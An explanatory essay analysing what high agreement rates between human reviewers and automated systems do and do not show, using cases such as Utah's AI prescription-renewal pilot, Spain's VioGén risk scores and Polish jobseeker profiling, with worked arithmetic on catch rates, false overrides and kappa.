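# What high agreement between human reviewers and automated systems does and does not show

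## Agreement rates and the two readings people give them

The agreement rate is the share of an automated system's outputs that a human reviewer lets stand. A reviewer who approves 990 of 1,000 automated recommendations has an agreement rate of 99%. Organisations can collect this number easily because each approval or rejection is logged. People draw opposite conclusions from a rate this high. Some conclude that the system is good, since a qualified person reviewed a thousand recommendations and objected to only ten. Others conclude that the reviewer isn't really checking, since a careful reviewer would surely have objected more often.

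In many kinds of work, an automated system produces an output and a person can approve, change or reject it before it takes effect. In a benefits office, software compares a claimant's documents with the eligibility rules, and a caseworker confirms the award or refusal. In a breast-screening clinic, software suggests a category for a mammogram, and a radiologist decides the final one. A programmer using a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands, sees a prompt before the agent acts and clicks to allow the action. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests.

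Which conclusion is right matters because laws, audits and companies all rely on human review. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found that 20 of them prohibit or restrict decisions that rest "solely" on automation. Whether an agency may use an algorithm at all can therefore depend on whether a person is involved. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose override and escalation rates among the indicators auditors could use to judge whether oversight is real. Companies cite high agreement when they ask for permission to operate with less review.

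### A good system or an absent reviewer

Utah officials have treated agreement as a sign of quality. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has run a pilot there in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions. In the opening phase, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board asked officials to suspend the pilot. They declined, and in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) they invited the board to look at "AI-to-physician concordance rates and escalation metrics to evaluate the system's performance", where "concordance" means agreement.

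The same measure helps determine when physician review is reduced. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the company must report its agreement rates with physicians every month. A "physician concordance rate" is also one of the benchmarks for the opening phase, which covers the first 250 patients. For the next 1,000, physicians would review renewals only after the fact. After that, they would review a monthly sample of 5–10%.

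Doctronic draws a similar inference in its proposal, which is part of the contract, from an earlier study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The system's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and the company concluded that the system could achieve "comparable clinical decision-making to human providers". According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the study persuaded Doctronic's founders that the system could be safe and reliable, and it impressed the state's Department of Commerce. The top diagnosis matched in only 81% of the same visits, so agreement was 18 points lower when measured by diagnosis instead of treatment plan.

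The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has also made the opposite inference, about police in Durham, England. In 2017 the force deployed a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls this "a classic case of automation bias", meaning that people deferred to the machine. Its evidence is how often officers followed the scores, together with observers' remarks that the scores guided decisions. But officers would also have followed the tool frequently if they had checked every score against the file and found most of them sound.

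Accounts of VioGén, the system Spanish police use to score a woman's risk of further violence from a partner or former partner, tend toward the same reading. Officers can in theory raise a score by hand, but AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) cites a 2014 study in which they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times story, reports a similar figure from officials, along with a judicial review of 98 homicides in which 55 of the women had scored negligible or low risk. The homicides are much stronger evidence than the 95%, because they show that women in mortal danger received low scores. They do not show whether the officers had studied those cases and found no reason to object, or had simply accepted the score.

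Which explanation is right affects what a government should fix. When Spain began overhauling VioGén, the judge Victoria Rosell, a former government delegate on gender violence, argued that data from more government databases could make the system more accurate, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Better data would improve the scores, but it would do little about an officer who never weighs them.

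Kasneci and Kasneci write that when people approve most outputs unchanged, the cause may be "strong model performance or ceremonial review". The American College of Physicians (2026) took a similar position on Utah, writing to the licensing board that concordance rates do not, "standing alone", establish that the tool is safe for independent use. The College asked for evaluations that look for clinically significant issues the system misses, as well as cases where it matches the clinician's result.

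### Terms

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 recommendations in the opening example were wrong, and the ten that the reviewer rejected included eight of the wrong ones and two correct ones.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of outputs that the reviewer lets stand | 990 of 1,000 (99%) |
| Override rate | Share of outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes; one minus the agreement rate | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
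| Error rate (e) | Share of outputs that are wrong before review | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| Catch rate (d) | Share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| False override rate (f) | Share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects | 2 of 980 (0.2%) |

An ordinary log gives only the agreement and override rates. Calculating the other figures requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and an organisation that already knew this would have little need for a reviewer. In the example, the reviewer approves twelve wrong recommendations, which take effect, and the log does not distinguish them from the 978 correct ones the reviewer also approves.

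Judging an output wrong requires a standard. If the output is a claimant's income, it can be checked against the actual income, but a forecast is harder to grade. According to The Star, about 8% of the women whom VioGén placed at negligible risk later reported further harm. People may disagree about whether each of those scores was an error or whether the mistake was calling an 8% risk negligible.

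The agreement rate depends on how agreement is counted. In the first five months of the Utah pilot, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as lab results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals. If a case counts as agreement when either physician approved, the rate rises to 97%, the figure in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Because the second physician reviewed only disputed cases, this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

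The system passed 28% of cases to a physician instead of recommending renewal. Physicians thought 69% of these escalations were appropriate and the rest overly cautious. If the 69% holds for every escalated case, pooling these cases with the recommended renewals gives an agreement rate of roughly 85%. This small pilot therefore yields agreement rates of 85%, 91% or 97%, all based on the judgments of Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review.

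*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output with less scrutiny than the evidence calls for. The EDPS illustrates it with a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI system's suggested categories. The radiologists were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, and even experienced ones were affected. Automation bias varies in degree, and a reviewer who has it may still catch many errors.

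*Rubber-stamping* is approving outputs regardless of whether they are right. Its opposite is *substantive review*, in which the reviewer is much more likely to reject a wrong output than a right one.

### What a record of approvals leaves out

By that definition, an accusation of rubber-stamping is a claim about what the reviewer would have done with a wrong output. Suppose a caseworker approves a benefit award that happens to be correct. She may have approved it because she read the file and saw that it was correct, or she may have approved it without reading the file. The log entry is the same either way, but what she would have done with a wrong award is different. *Counterfactual evidence* is evidence of what a reviewer would have done had the output been different, wrong or absent, and approvals of correct awards provide none, however many there are.

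A few rejections don't settle whether a reviewer is rubber-stamping, either. A reviewer who rejects every hundredth recommendation without reading it will have ten rejections in a thousand, the same total as the reviewer in the table. This reviewer is still rubber-stamping, because the rejections have nothing to do with the errors. The override rate doesn't show whether the rejected recommendations were the wrong ones.

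The EDPS treats a process as in effect automated if the operator accepts an output "primarily because it was made by an automated system". This is a sensible test, but it depends on the reviewer's reasons, which approval logs rarely record and the reviewer may not know.

The gap affects the safety evidence from Utah. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic analysed the cases in which its system and the clinicians disagreed and rated none of the reported cases above "minor-to-moderate risk". A harmful renewal that the physician also approved counts as agreement, so it never enters the analysis. The office adds that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is better evidence in one respect, because a patient can report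 harm whatever the physician decided. But the office warns that firm conclusions need more time.

Officials also argued that the pilot could continue because a physician reviews every refill, so the programme already operates safely. They were using the same physicians to catch the system's errors and to measure its quality. Both uses depend on physicians stopping bad renewals, and a concordance rate does not test whether they would. Knowing the system's error rate from another source can supply part of the missing evidence, and the next section works through the arithmetic.

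### Three failures that look alike

When a reviewer approves a wrong output, the reviewer may not have looked, may have looked and been unable to tell, or may have seen the error and been unable to act. The log shows an approval in each case. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues give a basis for separating these cases in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They hold that effective oversight depends on epistemic access (the overseer can find out what matters about the case), causal power (the overseer can change the result), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer who lacks any of these may let errors through, and the remedy depends on which one is missing.

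A reviewer may agree with a system because they approve its outputs without reading them, whether from fatigue, time pressure or trust. That trust may have been reasonable at first. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence justifies. Each satisfactory use adds a little reliance, while severe failures are too rare to correct it. Their account is conceptual and includes no measurements, but it explains how a conscientious reviewer could gradually start approving unread outputs without deciding to.

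Reviewers sometimes approve a system's error because it is too hard to see, even when they make an honest effort. For example, a human reviewer is supposed to notice when face recognition software makes a false match, which means pairing photographs of two different people. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) compared four commercial algorithms and found that the rate at which reviewers took different people for the same person varied nearly twofold across them. Reviewers' ability to detect false matches differed significantly even between algorithms with comparable error rates. An agency that changed suppliers could therefore catch a much smaller share of false matches, even with the same staff and procedures. The paper adds that trained examiners would probably do better. Urging reviewers to pay more attention would be a poor remedy if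 the mistaken pairs really do look alike.

A reviewer may see an error but be unable to act on it, either because they lack the formal power to change the result or because they don't dare to use it. The EDPS notes that operators hold back from overriding because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. As an example of missing power, it cites the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. That group was advising on a whole scheme, but a clerk who can flag a refusal but not reverse it is in the same position. The log records the clerk's case as agreement, but a manager could discover the failure by asking the clerk, who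 knows the output was wrong.

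## Why one agreement rate fits a careful and a careless reviewer

Each output that a reviewer rejects was either wrong or correct. The override rate is therefore the sum of two shares: the errors the reviewer caught and the correct outputs the reviewer rejected by mistake. The first share is the error rate e times the catch rate d. The second is the share of correct outputs, 1 − e, times the false override rate f. This gives

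override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

and the agreement rate is one minus that sum. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, the two shares were 0.8% and 0.2%, which add up to the override rate of 1%.

The equation comes from sorting every output into one of four groups:

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | e·d | e·(1 − d) | e |
| Correct output | (1 − e)·f | (1 − e)·(1 − f) | 1 − e |
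| All | override rate | agreement rate | 1 |

An approval log supplies only the bottom row of the table, and either rate in that row determines the other. Filling in the rest takes three numbers, e, d and f, and many combinations of them produce the same override rate.

Epidemiologists know this equation from disease testing. When a test is imperfect, the share of people or animals who test positive depends on how common the disease is (e), how often the test detects it (d) and how often the test gives a false alarm (f). Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that the model has three parameters while the data provide "only one piece of information". Specialists overlook the problem too. Lewis and Torgerson cite a review of 69 prevalence studies that lacked a reliable reference test, none of which estimated the true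 prevalence or indicated how accurate its tests were.

### Three reviewers with 99% agreement

Suppose reviewers A, B and C each examine 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations and reject 100. All three have an agreement rate of 99%. Because the decisions are yes or no, a rejection corrects the result if the recommendation was wrong and introduces an error if it was correct.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
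| Wrong before review | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 90 | 50 | about 1 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 10 | 50 | about 99 |
| Catch rate (d) | 90% | 5% | about 1% |
| False override rate (f) | 0.1% | 0.6% | about 1% |
| Wrong after review | 20 | 1,000 | about 198 |

Reviewer A has a good system and checks it carefully. A misses ten errors and wrongly changes ten correct results, which leaves 20 wrong results instead of the 100 there would have been without review.

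B's system is wrong one time in ten. B catches 50 errors but also overturns 50 correct recommendations, so there are still 1,000 wrong results after the review, though some of them now affect different people.

C has the same good system as A but rejects 100 recommendations at random. Since 1% of the recommendations are wrong, C rejects about one wrong recommendation and about 99 correct ones. C ends up with nearly twice as many wrong results as there would have been with no reviewer.

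An auditor who learned the systems' error rates could tell that B's situation differs from A's, but still couldn't distinguish A from C, because their systems have the same error rate and their logs have the same totals.

### How far the results can differ

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the best and worst results that any given agreement rate allows. In their main example, a system makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven correct and three wrong, and a person follows seven and overrides three. If the person overrides the three wrong recommendations, all ten decisions are right. If the person overrides three correct ones, the three wrong recommendations also stand, and only four decisions are right. So a person who follows 70% of the advice from a system that is 70% accurate can end up anywhere from 40% to 100% accurate. If that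 person can't tell good advice from bad, they would average 58%, less than the 70% they would get by accepting everything.

The range is much narrower when agreement is very high. Each override changes one decision, so the final accuracy can't differ from the system's accuracy by more than the override rate. With 99% agreement and a system that is 90% accurate, the final accuracy must be between 89% and 91%. B ends at exactly 90%. A and C start from 99% and could end between 98% and 100%. A reaches 99.8% and C falls to about 98%.

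A 99% agreement rate therefore shows, without any outside knowledge, that review has changed overall accuracy by at most one percentage point for decisions of this kind. If the final decisions are good, that is almost entirely due to the system. One point can still matter a great deal, because A's review removes four-fifths of the wrong results and a plain accuracy figure gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a fatal one.

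With so few overrides, a lucky reviewer can also look skilled. Schoeffer and colleagues consider 100 recommendations from a system that is 60% accurate, and a person who follows 95 of them and overrides five without being able to tell which are correct. That person has a 31% chance of making more correct decisions than the system would have made alone.

### What a known error rate adds

An outside estimate of the error rate does settle some cases. A reviewer can't catch more errors than they reject outputs, so e·d is never larger than the override rate. Dividing by e gives an upper limit on the catch rate:

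catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

For B the limit is 1% ÷ 10%, or 10%. Anyone who knew that B's system was wrong one time in ten could conclude, without opening any files, that B misses at least 90% of the errors. (B actually misses 95%.) For A and C the limit is 1% ÷ 1%, or 100%, which rules nothing out.

An agreement rate limits the share of errors a reviewer can be catching only when the system errs more often than the reviewer objects. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests and reject 3%. If 10% of requests should be rejected, users are stopping at most 30% of the bad ones. If only 1% should be rejected, they could be stopping all of the bad ones or none.

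The error rate has to describe the outputs that the reviewer saw. Lewis and Torgerson warn that a diagnostic test's accuracy varies between populations, and they advise considerable caution about manufacturers' figures. The same applies to a software vendor's figure. A system that misread 1% of the documents in the vendor's trial may misread 5% of those that a benefits office receives, which would make the limit on the catch rate five times lower.

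### A reviewer who never objects

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a proposal for overseeing AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) writes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". Whether this follows from 100% agreement depends on how many errors the operator is likely to have encountered.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 approvals and no rejections. The reviewer may approve everything, which would be certain to produce such a log. Or the reviewer may be fairly competent, catching half of all errors and never rejecting a correct output. If the system's error rate is e, the competent reviewer has a 0.5e chance of objecting in any one case, and a (1 − 0.5e)^1000 chance of never objecting in 1,000 independent cases.

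| Error rate | Errors expected in 1,000 cases | Chance that the competent reviewer rejects none | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.007 | 150 |
| 5% | 50 | about 1 in 100 billion | about 100 billion |

The *likelihood ratio* in the last column is how many times more probable the log is if the reviewer approves everything than if the reviewer is the competent one. A manager can use it to work out how far to revise an earlier opinion. Suppose the manager is sure that the reviewer is one of these two types and starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the reviewer approves everything. If the system's error rate is 0.1%, the spotless log should raise that chance to only about 15%. At an error rate of 1% it should rise to about 94%, and at 5% the manager can be practically certain that the reviewer approves everything. Ghanem's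 rule is therefore sound for a system with a 5% error rate but too strong for one with a 0.1% error rate.

Real reviewers sometimes reject correct outputs, so a log without rejections is a little stronger evidence of carelessness than the table suggests. If the competent reviewer also wrongly rejects one correct output in a thousand, that reviewer's chance of producing such a log at the 0.1% error rate falls from 0.61 to 0.22, and the likelihood ratio rises from 1.6 to 4.5.

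The inference is weaker if errors cluster, because the calculation treats the cases as independent. A faulty update might cause hundreds of errors in one week and none for months afterwards. A thousand cases from those months could contain no errors even if the long-run error rate is 5%.

The ratio also compares only two kinds of reviewer. A third kind reads every file closely but catches just 1% of the errors because the rest are too hard to see. If 5% of cases contain an error, this reviewer has a 61% chance of rejecting nothing in 1,000 cases. A log with no rejections is therefore strong evidence that the reviewer catches very few errors, but we can't tell from it whether the reviewer is idle or is trying and failing.

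Ghanem also suggests regularly comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate to check vigilance. B would fail this check, because B overrides 1% of recommendations while the machine gets 10% wrong. C would pass, because both rates are 1%, even though C rejects recommendations at random. Ghanem pairs the comparison with a measure of how many deliberately inserted faults the reviewer catches, and C would score badly on that. In their Dagstuhl report, Langer and colleagues also list detecting and overriding erroneous outputs among the measures of effective oversight.

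### Telling errors apart and being willing to reject

Psychologists ran into a similar problem in memory research. Suppose a person studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says each one is familiar. The person may have an excellent memory or may say yes to any face. To find out which, the experimenter has to mix in faces the person has never seen.

*Signal detection theory* describes such judgments with two quantities. Applied to review, it assumes that each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects the output if the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer's suspicion separates wrong outputs from correct ones. *Response bias* is how readily the reviewer rejects outputs, which depends on the threshold.

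Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using the theory to study what helps people detect faulty outputs. They apply it to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Tasks, systems and people can all affect both quantities.

The theory usually measures sensitivity as the number of standard deviations between a reviewer's average suspicion of wrong recommendations and their average suspicion of correct ones. If suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, the catch rate and the false override rate together determine this distance. It is about 4.4 for A, 0.9 for B and zero for C. B has some ability to detect errors, since B is nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one, but B still misses 95% of the errors.

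Telling B to be stricter would do harm if B's sensitivity stayed the same. To catch half of the errors, B would also have to reject about 19% of the correct recommendations, or about 1,670, and the number of wrong results would rise from 1,000 to about 2,170. B needs better information, more training or an easier way to see the errors.

A could get worse for a different reason. Suppose A's manager starts questioning every override, and A responds by rejecting only the most blatant errors. A now catches 50 errors instead of 90 and almost never rejects a correct recommendation. The agreement rate rises from 99% to 99.5%, but wrong results also increase, from 20 to 50. A can still recognise errors as well as before, so more training would not help.

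Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, which examines what people lose when they use AI advice badly. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when their own judgment differed from its advice. Cases where the two already agreed don't count, because the person would make the same decision whether they followed the advice or ignored it.

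They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but always in the best cases. The gap between the two is the "discrimination loss", which comes from trusting the AI in the wrong cases. A separate "reliance loss" comes from trusting it too often or too rarely. Two people can follow the AI in the same share of disputed cases and have very different discrimination losses.

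An ordinary approval log can't be used to calculate reliance in this sense, because it doesn't record what the reviewer would have concluded alone. The cases behind a 99% agreement rate might be almost all easy ones that the reviewer would have answered the same way unaided, or they might include hundreds in which the reviewer had doubts and deferred.

### Why kappa does not help

Researchers who compare two raters often distrust raw agreement, since some of it arises by chance. Two coins flipped together will match about half the time, as *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* illustrates. The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance:

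kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Beyond kappa* explains that chance agreement is what the two raters would reach if their ratings were uncorrelated. Kappa is useful when two radiologists read the same scans in separate rooms, because agreement beyond chance suggests that both are responding to something in the scans. But a reviewer who has already seen the system's output may agree because they copied it, and kappa does not correct for copying.

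Suppose software recommends awarding half of 10,000 benefit claims and refusing the rest, and a caseworker approves every recommendation unread. The observed agreement is 100% and the expected agreement is 50%, so kappa is 1, the highest possible score. A, B and C would each score 0.98 on the same mix of claims if they rejected equal numbers of award and refusal recommendations.

Now suppose every output is of the same kind, as when a coding agent asks to go ahead and the user can only allow or refuse. The agent's answer always counts as "yes", and a user with 99% agreement says "yes" 99% of the time. Expected and observed agreement are both 99%, so kappa is 0 whether the user reviews like A, B or C. Changing the mix of outputs lowers kappa from 0.98 to 0, but kappa doesn't distinguish the careful reviewer from the random one with either mix.

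Statisticians have long known that kappa can be low even when observed agreement is high. According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, this happens because kappa depends only on how often the raters give each rating. If two experts put most cases in one category because most cases belong there, kappa does not account for their expertise.

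Like the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, the crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) were swayed by output they had seen. They received a language model's suggestions while labelling deliberately ambiguous material, and they showed *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a value or answer one has already seen. The paper notes that specialists might be less susceptible.

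*DyMT-ESB* (2026), which evaluates social bias in conversations with language models, distinguishes the two kinds of agreement. In an initial phase, the human annotators' labels were moderately consistent with those of an AI judge. The annotators then reviewed the cases where they had disagreed with the judge, this time seeing its label and reasoning, and found many of its labels acceptable. The paper cautions that this later result "should not be interpreted as an independent agreement measure". The second look in Utah also covered only disputed renewals, so it could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

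### Frequent overrides are no proof of care

Agreement of 99% can hide a careless reviewer, but 90% is not necessarily more reassuring. A reviewer who rejects more outputs than the system gets wrong must have rejected some correct ones. If a system has a 1% error rate and a reviewer overrides 10% of its outputs, the reviewer has rejected at least 9% of the correct ones, even if they caught every error.

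Even a reviewer who catches most errors can raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Lewis and Torgerson give the example of a blood test for tuberculosis in cattle that detects 91% of infected animals and wrongly flags 3.5% of healthy ones. In a herd where slightly under 1% of the animals are infected, about 80% of the positive results are false.

A reviewer with the same detection and false-alarm rates, checking 10,000 outputs of which 96 are wrong, would catch 87 errors and reject about 347 correct outputs. The override rate would be 4.3%, which might look like healthy scepticism. If each rejection reverses the decision, the number of wrong results rises from 96 to about 355. If a rejection only sends the case to a colleague for another look, the false alarms may only cause some delay.

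Experiments have produced similar patterns. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which participants received advice from a system that was about 67% accurate. In one condition, participants overrode 14% of the recommendations. Correct recommendations made up 10 of those 14 percentage points and wrong ones made up 4, which is about the split that random overrides would produce. The participants ended up about six percentage points less accurate than the system alone.

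In another reanalysed experiment, the system was 57% accurate and participants in the baseline condition overrode 40% of its recommendations. Just over half of these overrides were justified, so together they raised accuracy by little more than two percentage points.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that organisations combine correction rates with qualitative reviews of individual cases, because a high correction rate "does not necessarily equate to desirable oversight". A minimum override rate would be a poor substitute for these reviews. C could meet it by rejecting more recommendations at random, and because C's system is so accurate, nearly every extra rejection would replace a correct result with a wrong one.

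## Other causes of near-total agreement

The calculations so far assume that the system's outputs reach the reviewer unchanged and that a reviewer who spots an error will reject the output. In practice, people may correct a case before the reviewer sees it, and a reviewer who disagrees may avoid formally overriding the system. A flawed system and an attentive reviewer can therefore produce an agreement rate near 100%, which people usually take to mean that the system is accurate or the reviewer is inattentive.

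### Repairs before the decision

One well-documented case involves no software. Judges on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decide in secret whether to approve Justice Department lawyers' applications for intelligence surveillance. The press often reports that the court approves more than 99% of them. In two letters to members of Congress, Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, explained why the rate is so high.

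The government normally submits a draft, known as a "read copy", at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A court attorney checks the draft against the law, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The staff then tell the government the judge's preliminary view. The government can amend the application, ask for a hearing, submit it unchanged or drop it. The 99% figure covers only final applications, so it leaves out drafts that the government abandoned after learning the judge would probably refuse.

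From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted. Some changes were to the information the government supplied, and others were to the powers the court granted. The figure excludes corrections of typing errors. If these changes count as disagreements, the court accepted only about 76% of matters as the government first presented them. Walton gave no separate figure for abandoned applications.

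Like any override rate, the 24.4% figure does not measure how important the changes were. The judges may have narrowed many improper requests, or they may mostly have asked for an extra paragraph of explanation. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told the technology magazine CIO that the figure was "practically useless" without a better sense of what the court was objecting to. Walton acknowledged that it "can be a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. Still, unless the court's count is badly wrong, its judges and staff were not simply approving whatever the government first sent.

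Texas Public Radio (2013) noted that the letters could support an accusation that the court worked "hand in glove" with the government, because court staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week. Walton gave the low end of the range as once or twice a month. Frequent meetings could mean that the staff were pressing the lawyers to fix weak applications or helping them get applications approved, and we would need to see the drafts to know which.

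Judges approve ordinary criminal wiretaps at an even higher rate. Walton cited figures showing that they declined to authorise only five of 13,593 requests from 2008 to 2012, an approval rate of 99.96%. According to Walton, other federal courts also use drafts for these applications, so this rate too may leave out objections that judges raised at the draft stage.

The same thing can happen with an automated system. Suppose junior caseworkers correct the software's worst benefit decisions before a senior officer sees them. The officer then approves nearly everything, and an auditor who has only the officer's log might conclude that the software is excellent. The evidence against this is in the earlier versions of the decisions, the withdrawn cases and the staff messages.

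### Control that leaves no interventions

Once submitters learn what the reviewer will refuse, they stop writing applications that would draw objections, so their drafts are no longer informative. Political scientists have argued about a similar problem in the oversight of government agencies. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran examined it in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, a 1983 article about the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for competition and consumer protection.

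Weingast and Moran argued that congressional hearings and sanctions can be rare even when Congress has strong control over its agencies. Many observers had taken their scarcity as a sign of neglect. But Congress controls agencies' budgets and influences their appointments, so an agency that knows what Congress wants has good reason to provide it without being told. The better these incentives work, the less often Congress has to intervene. Strong control and neglect can therefore both result in few hearings and sanctions. Social scientists use the term *observational equivalence* when two explanations predict the same observations, so that the observations can't be used to tell which is right.

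Weingast and Moran looked for something on which the two explanations differ. If Congress controlled the commission, the commission's choice of cases should shift with the political leanings of its Senate overseers, and Weingast and Moran reported that it did. Terry Moe disputed this in *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"* (1987), arguing that they had not shown how the legislators' wishes became the agency's decisions and had neglected other influences, including the president and the agency's own staff. An agency may move in the same direction as its overseers for reasons unrelated to them.

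A manager could apply the same idea to human review by checking whether submissions change when the reviewer's standards change. Suppose a new senior officer is known to insist on a payslip for every income figure. If junior caseworkers start attaching payslips before the officer has rejected anything, they are anticipating the review. Moe's objection applies here too, since a new office-wide rule about payslips would have the same effect.

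Anticipation depends on what submitters believe about the reviewer, and the belief can outlast the facts. If the senior officer stops reading files, the junior caseworkers may go on preparing them carefully until somebody notices. For a while, agreement is high and few errors get through, even though the officer checks nothing. (Philosophers also ask whether a person can control a result without ever intervening, a question that comes up later in connection with changed decisions.)

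### The cost of overriding

Poland's system for profiling the unemployed shows how a reviewer can disagree with a result but leave it unchanged. From May 2014 to June 2019, job centres used software to sort jobseekers into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. People in the second profile had the widest choice, while those in the third profile, roughly a third of the unemployed, could get almost nothing.

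*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the system worked. It used 24 questions with fixed answers. The software answered eight of them from recorded details such as age, education and length of unemployment. A counsellor interviewed the jobseeker and chose the other answers from lists that the jobseeker was not supposed to see. The software gave each answer a score, calculated the jobseeker's "distance from labour market" and "job readiness", and proposed a profile.

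The counsellor could change the proposed profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, so the agreement rate was above 99.4%. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) includes ministry data that match this figure for the system's first half-year. About half of the staff who did the profiling never made a correction, and 32% of job centres recorded none. Corrections probably became more common later, but they stayed below 4%.

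Counsellors could accept a profile without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a reminder that it registered every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite both the time needed to write a justification and the possibility of inspection as reasons why counsellors so rarely changed profiles. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, so spending two minutes on a justification would have made it more than a third longer. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* also reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

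Burdens like these can lead counsellors to change only the most blatantly wrong profiles, as reviewer A did under the manager who questioned every override. If this is why agreement is high, the few remaining overrides should mostly be justified, and dropping the requirement to explain overrides should raise the override rate.

A third of the job centres recorded no corrections. At the national rate, a centre that profiled 1,000 people would make about six corrections on average, and would have only a 0.3% chance of making none. Chance is therefore a poor explanation unless these centres were very small, and local management is a more likely one. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, partly because of policy and organisational factors. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska,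 2025) adds professional and technological factors, and points out that earlier research had concentrated on the cognitive limits that make people rely too much on machines.

In a 2019 survey reported by Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, one employee at each of 190 job centres described what they did when the automatic result seemed wrong. Nine per cent said they never corrected it, 24% usually didn't, 9% did so half the time, 40% usually did and 18% always did. So a third said they left most or all of the results they doubted unchanged. These answers are more useful than an approval log because they concern only cases in which the employee disagreed, but employees may not describe their own conduct accurately.

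If "usually" in the survey means three times in four and "usually not" means one time in four, the average respondent corrected roughly 58% of doubtful results. Since corrections never reached 4% of all profiles, staff would have doubted fewer than about 7% of profiles. That is surprisingly few for a system that staff disliked so much. Respondents may have overstated how often they made corrections, or dealt with some of their doubts in another way.

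Staff could also accept that a profile was correct under the rules while thinking the rules were bad. *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* ("Profiling assistance for the unemployed"; Flaszyńska, 2020) describes a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, in which 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct assistance better and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. A counsellor with those views had no particular reason to override an individual result.

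The counsellors had formal authority to change a profile, which is one of the legal criteria in the next section. But they seldom used it, and checking only whether they had that authority would not have revealed why.

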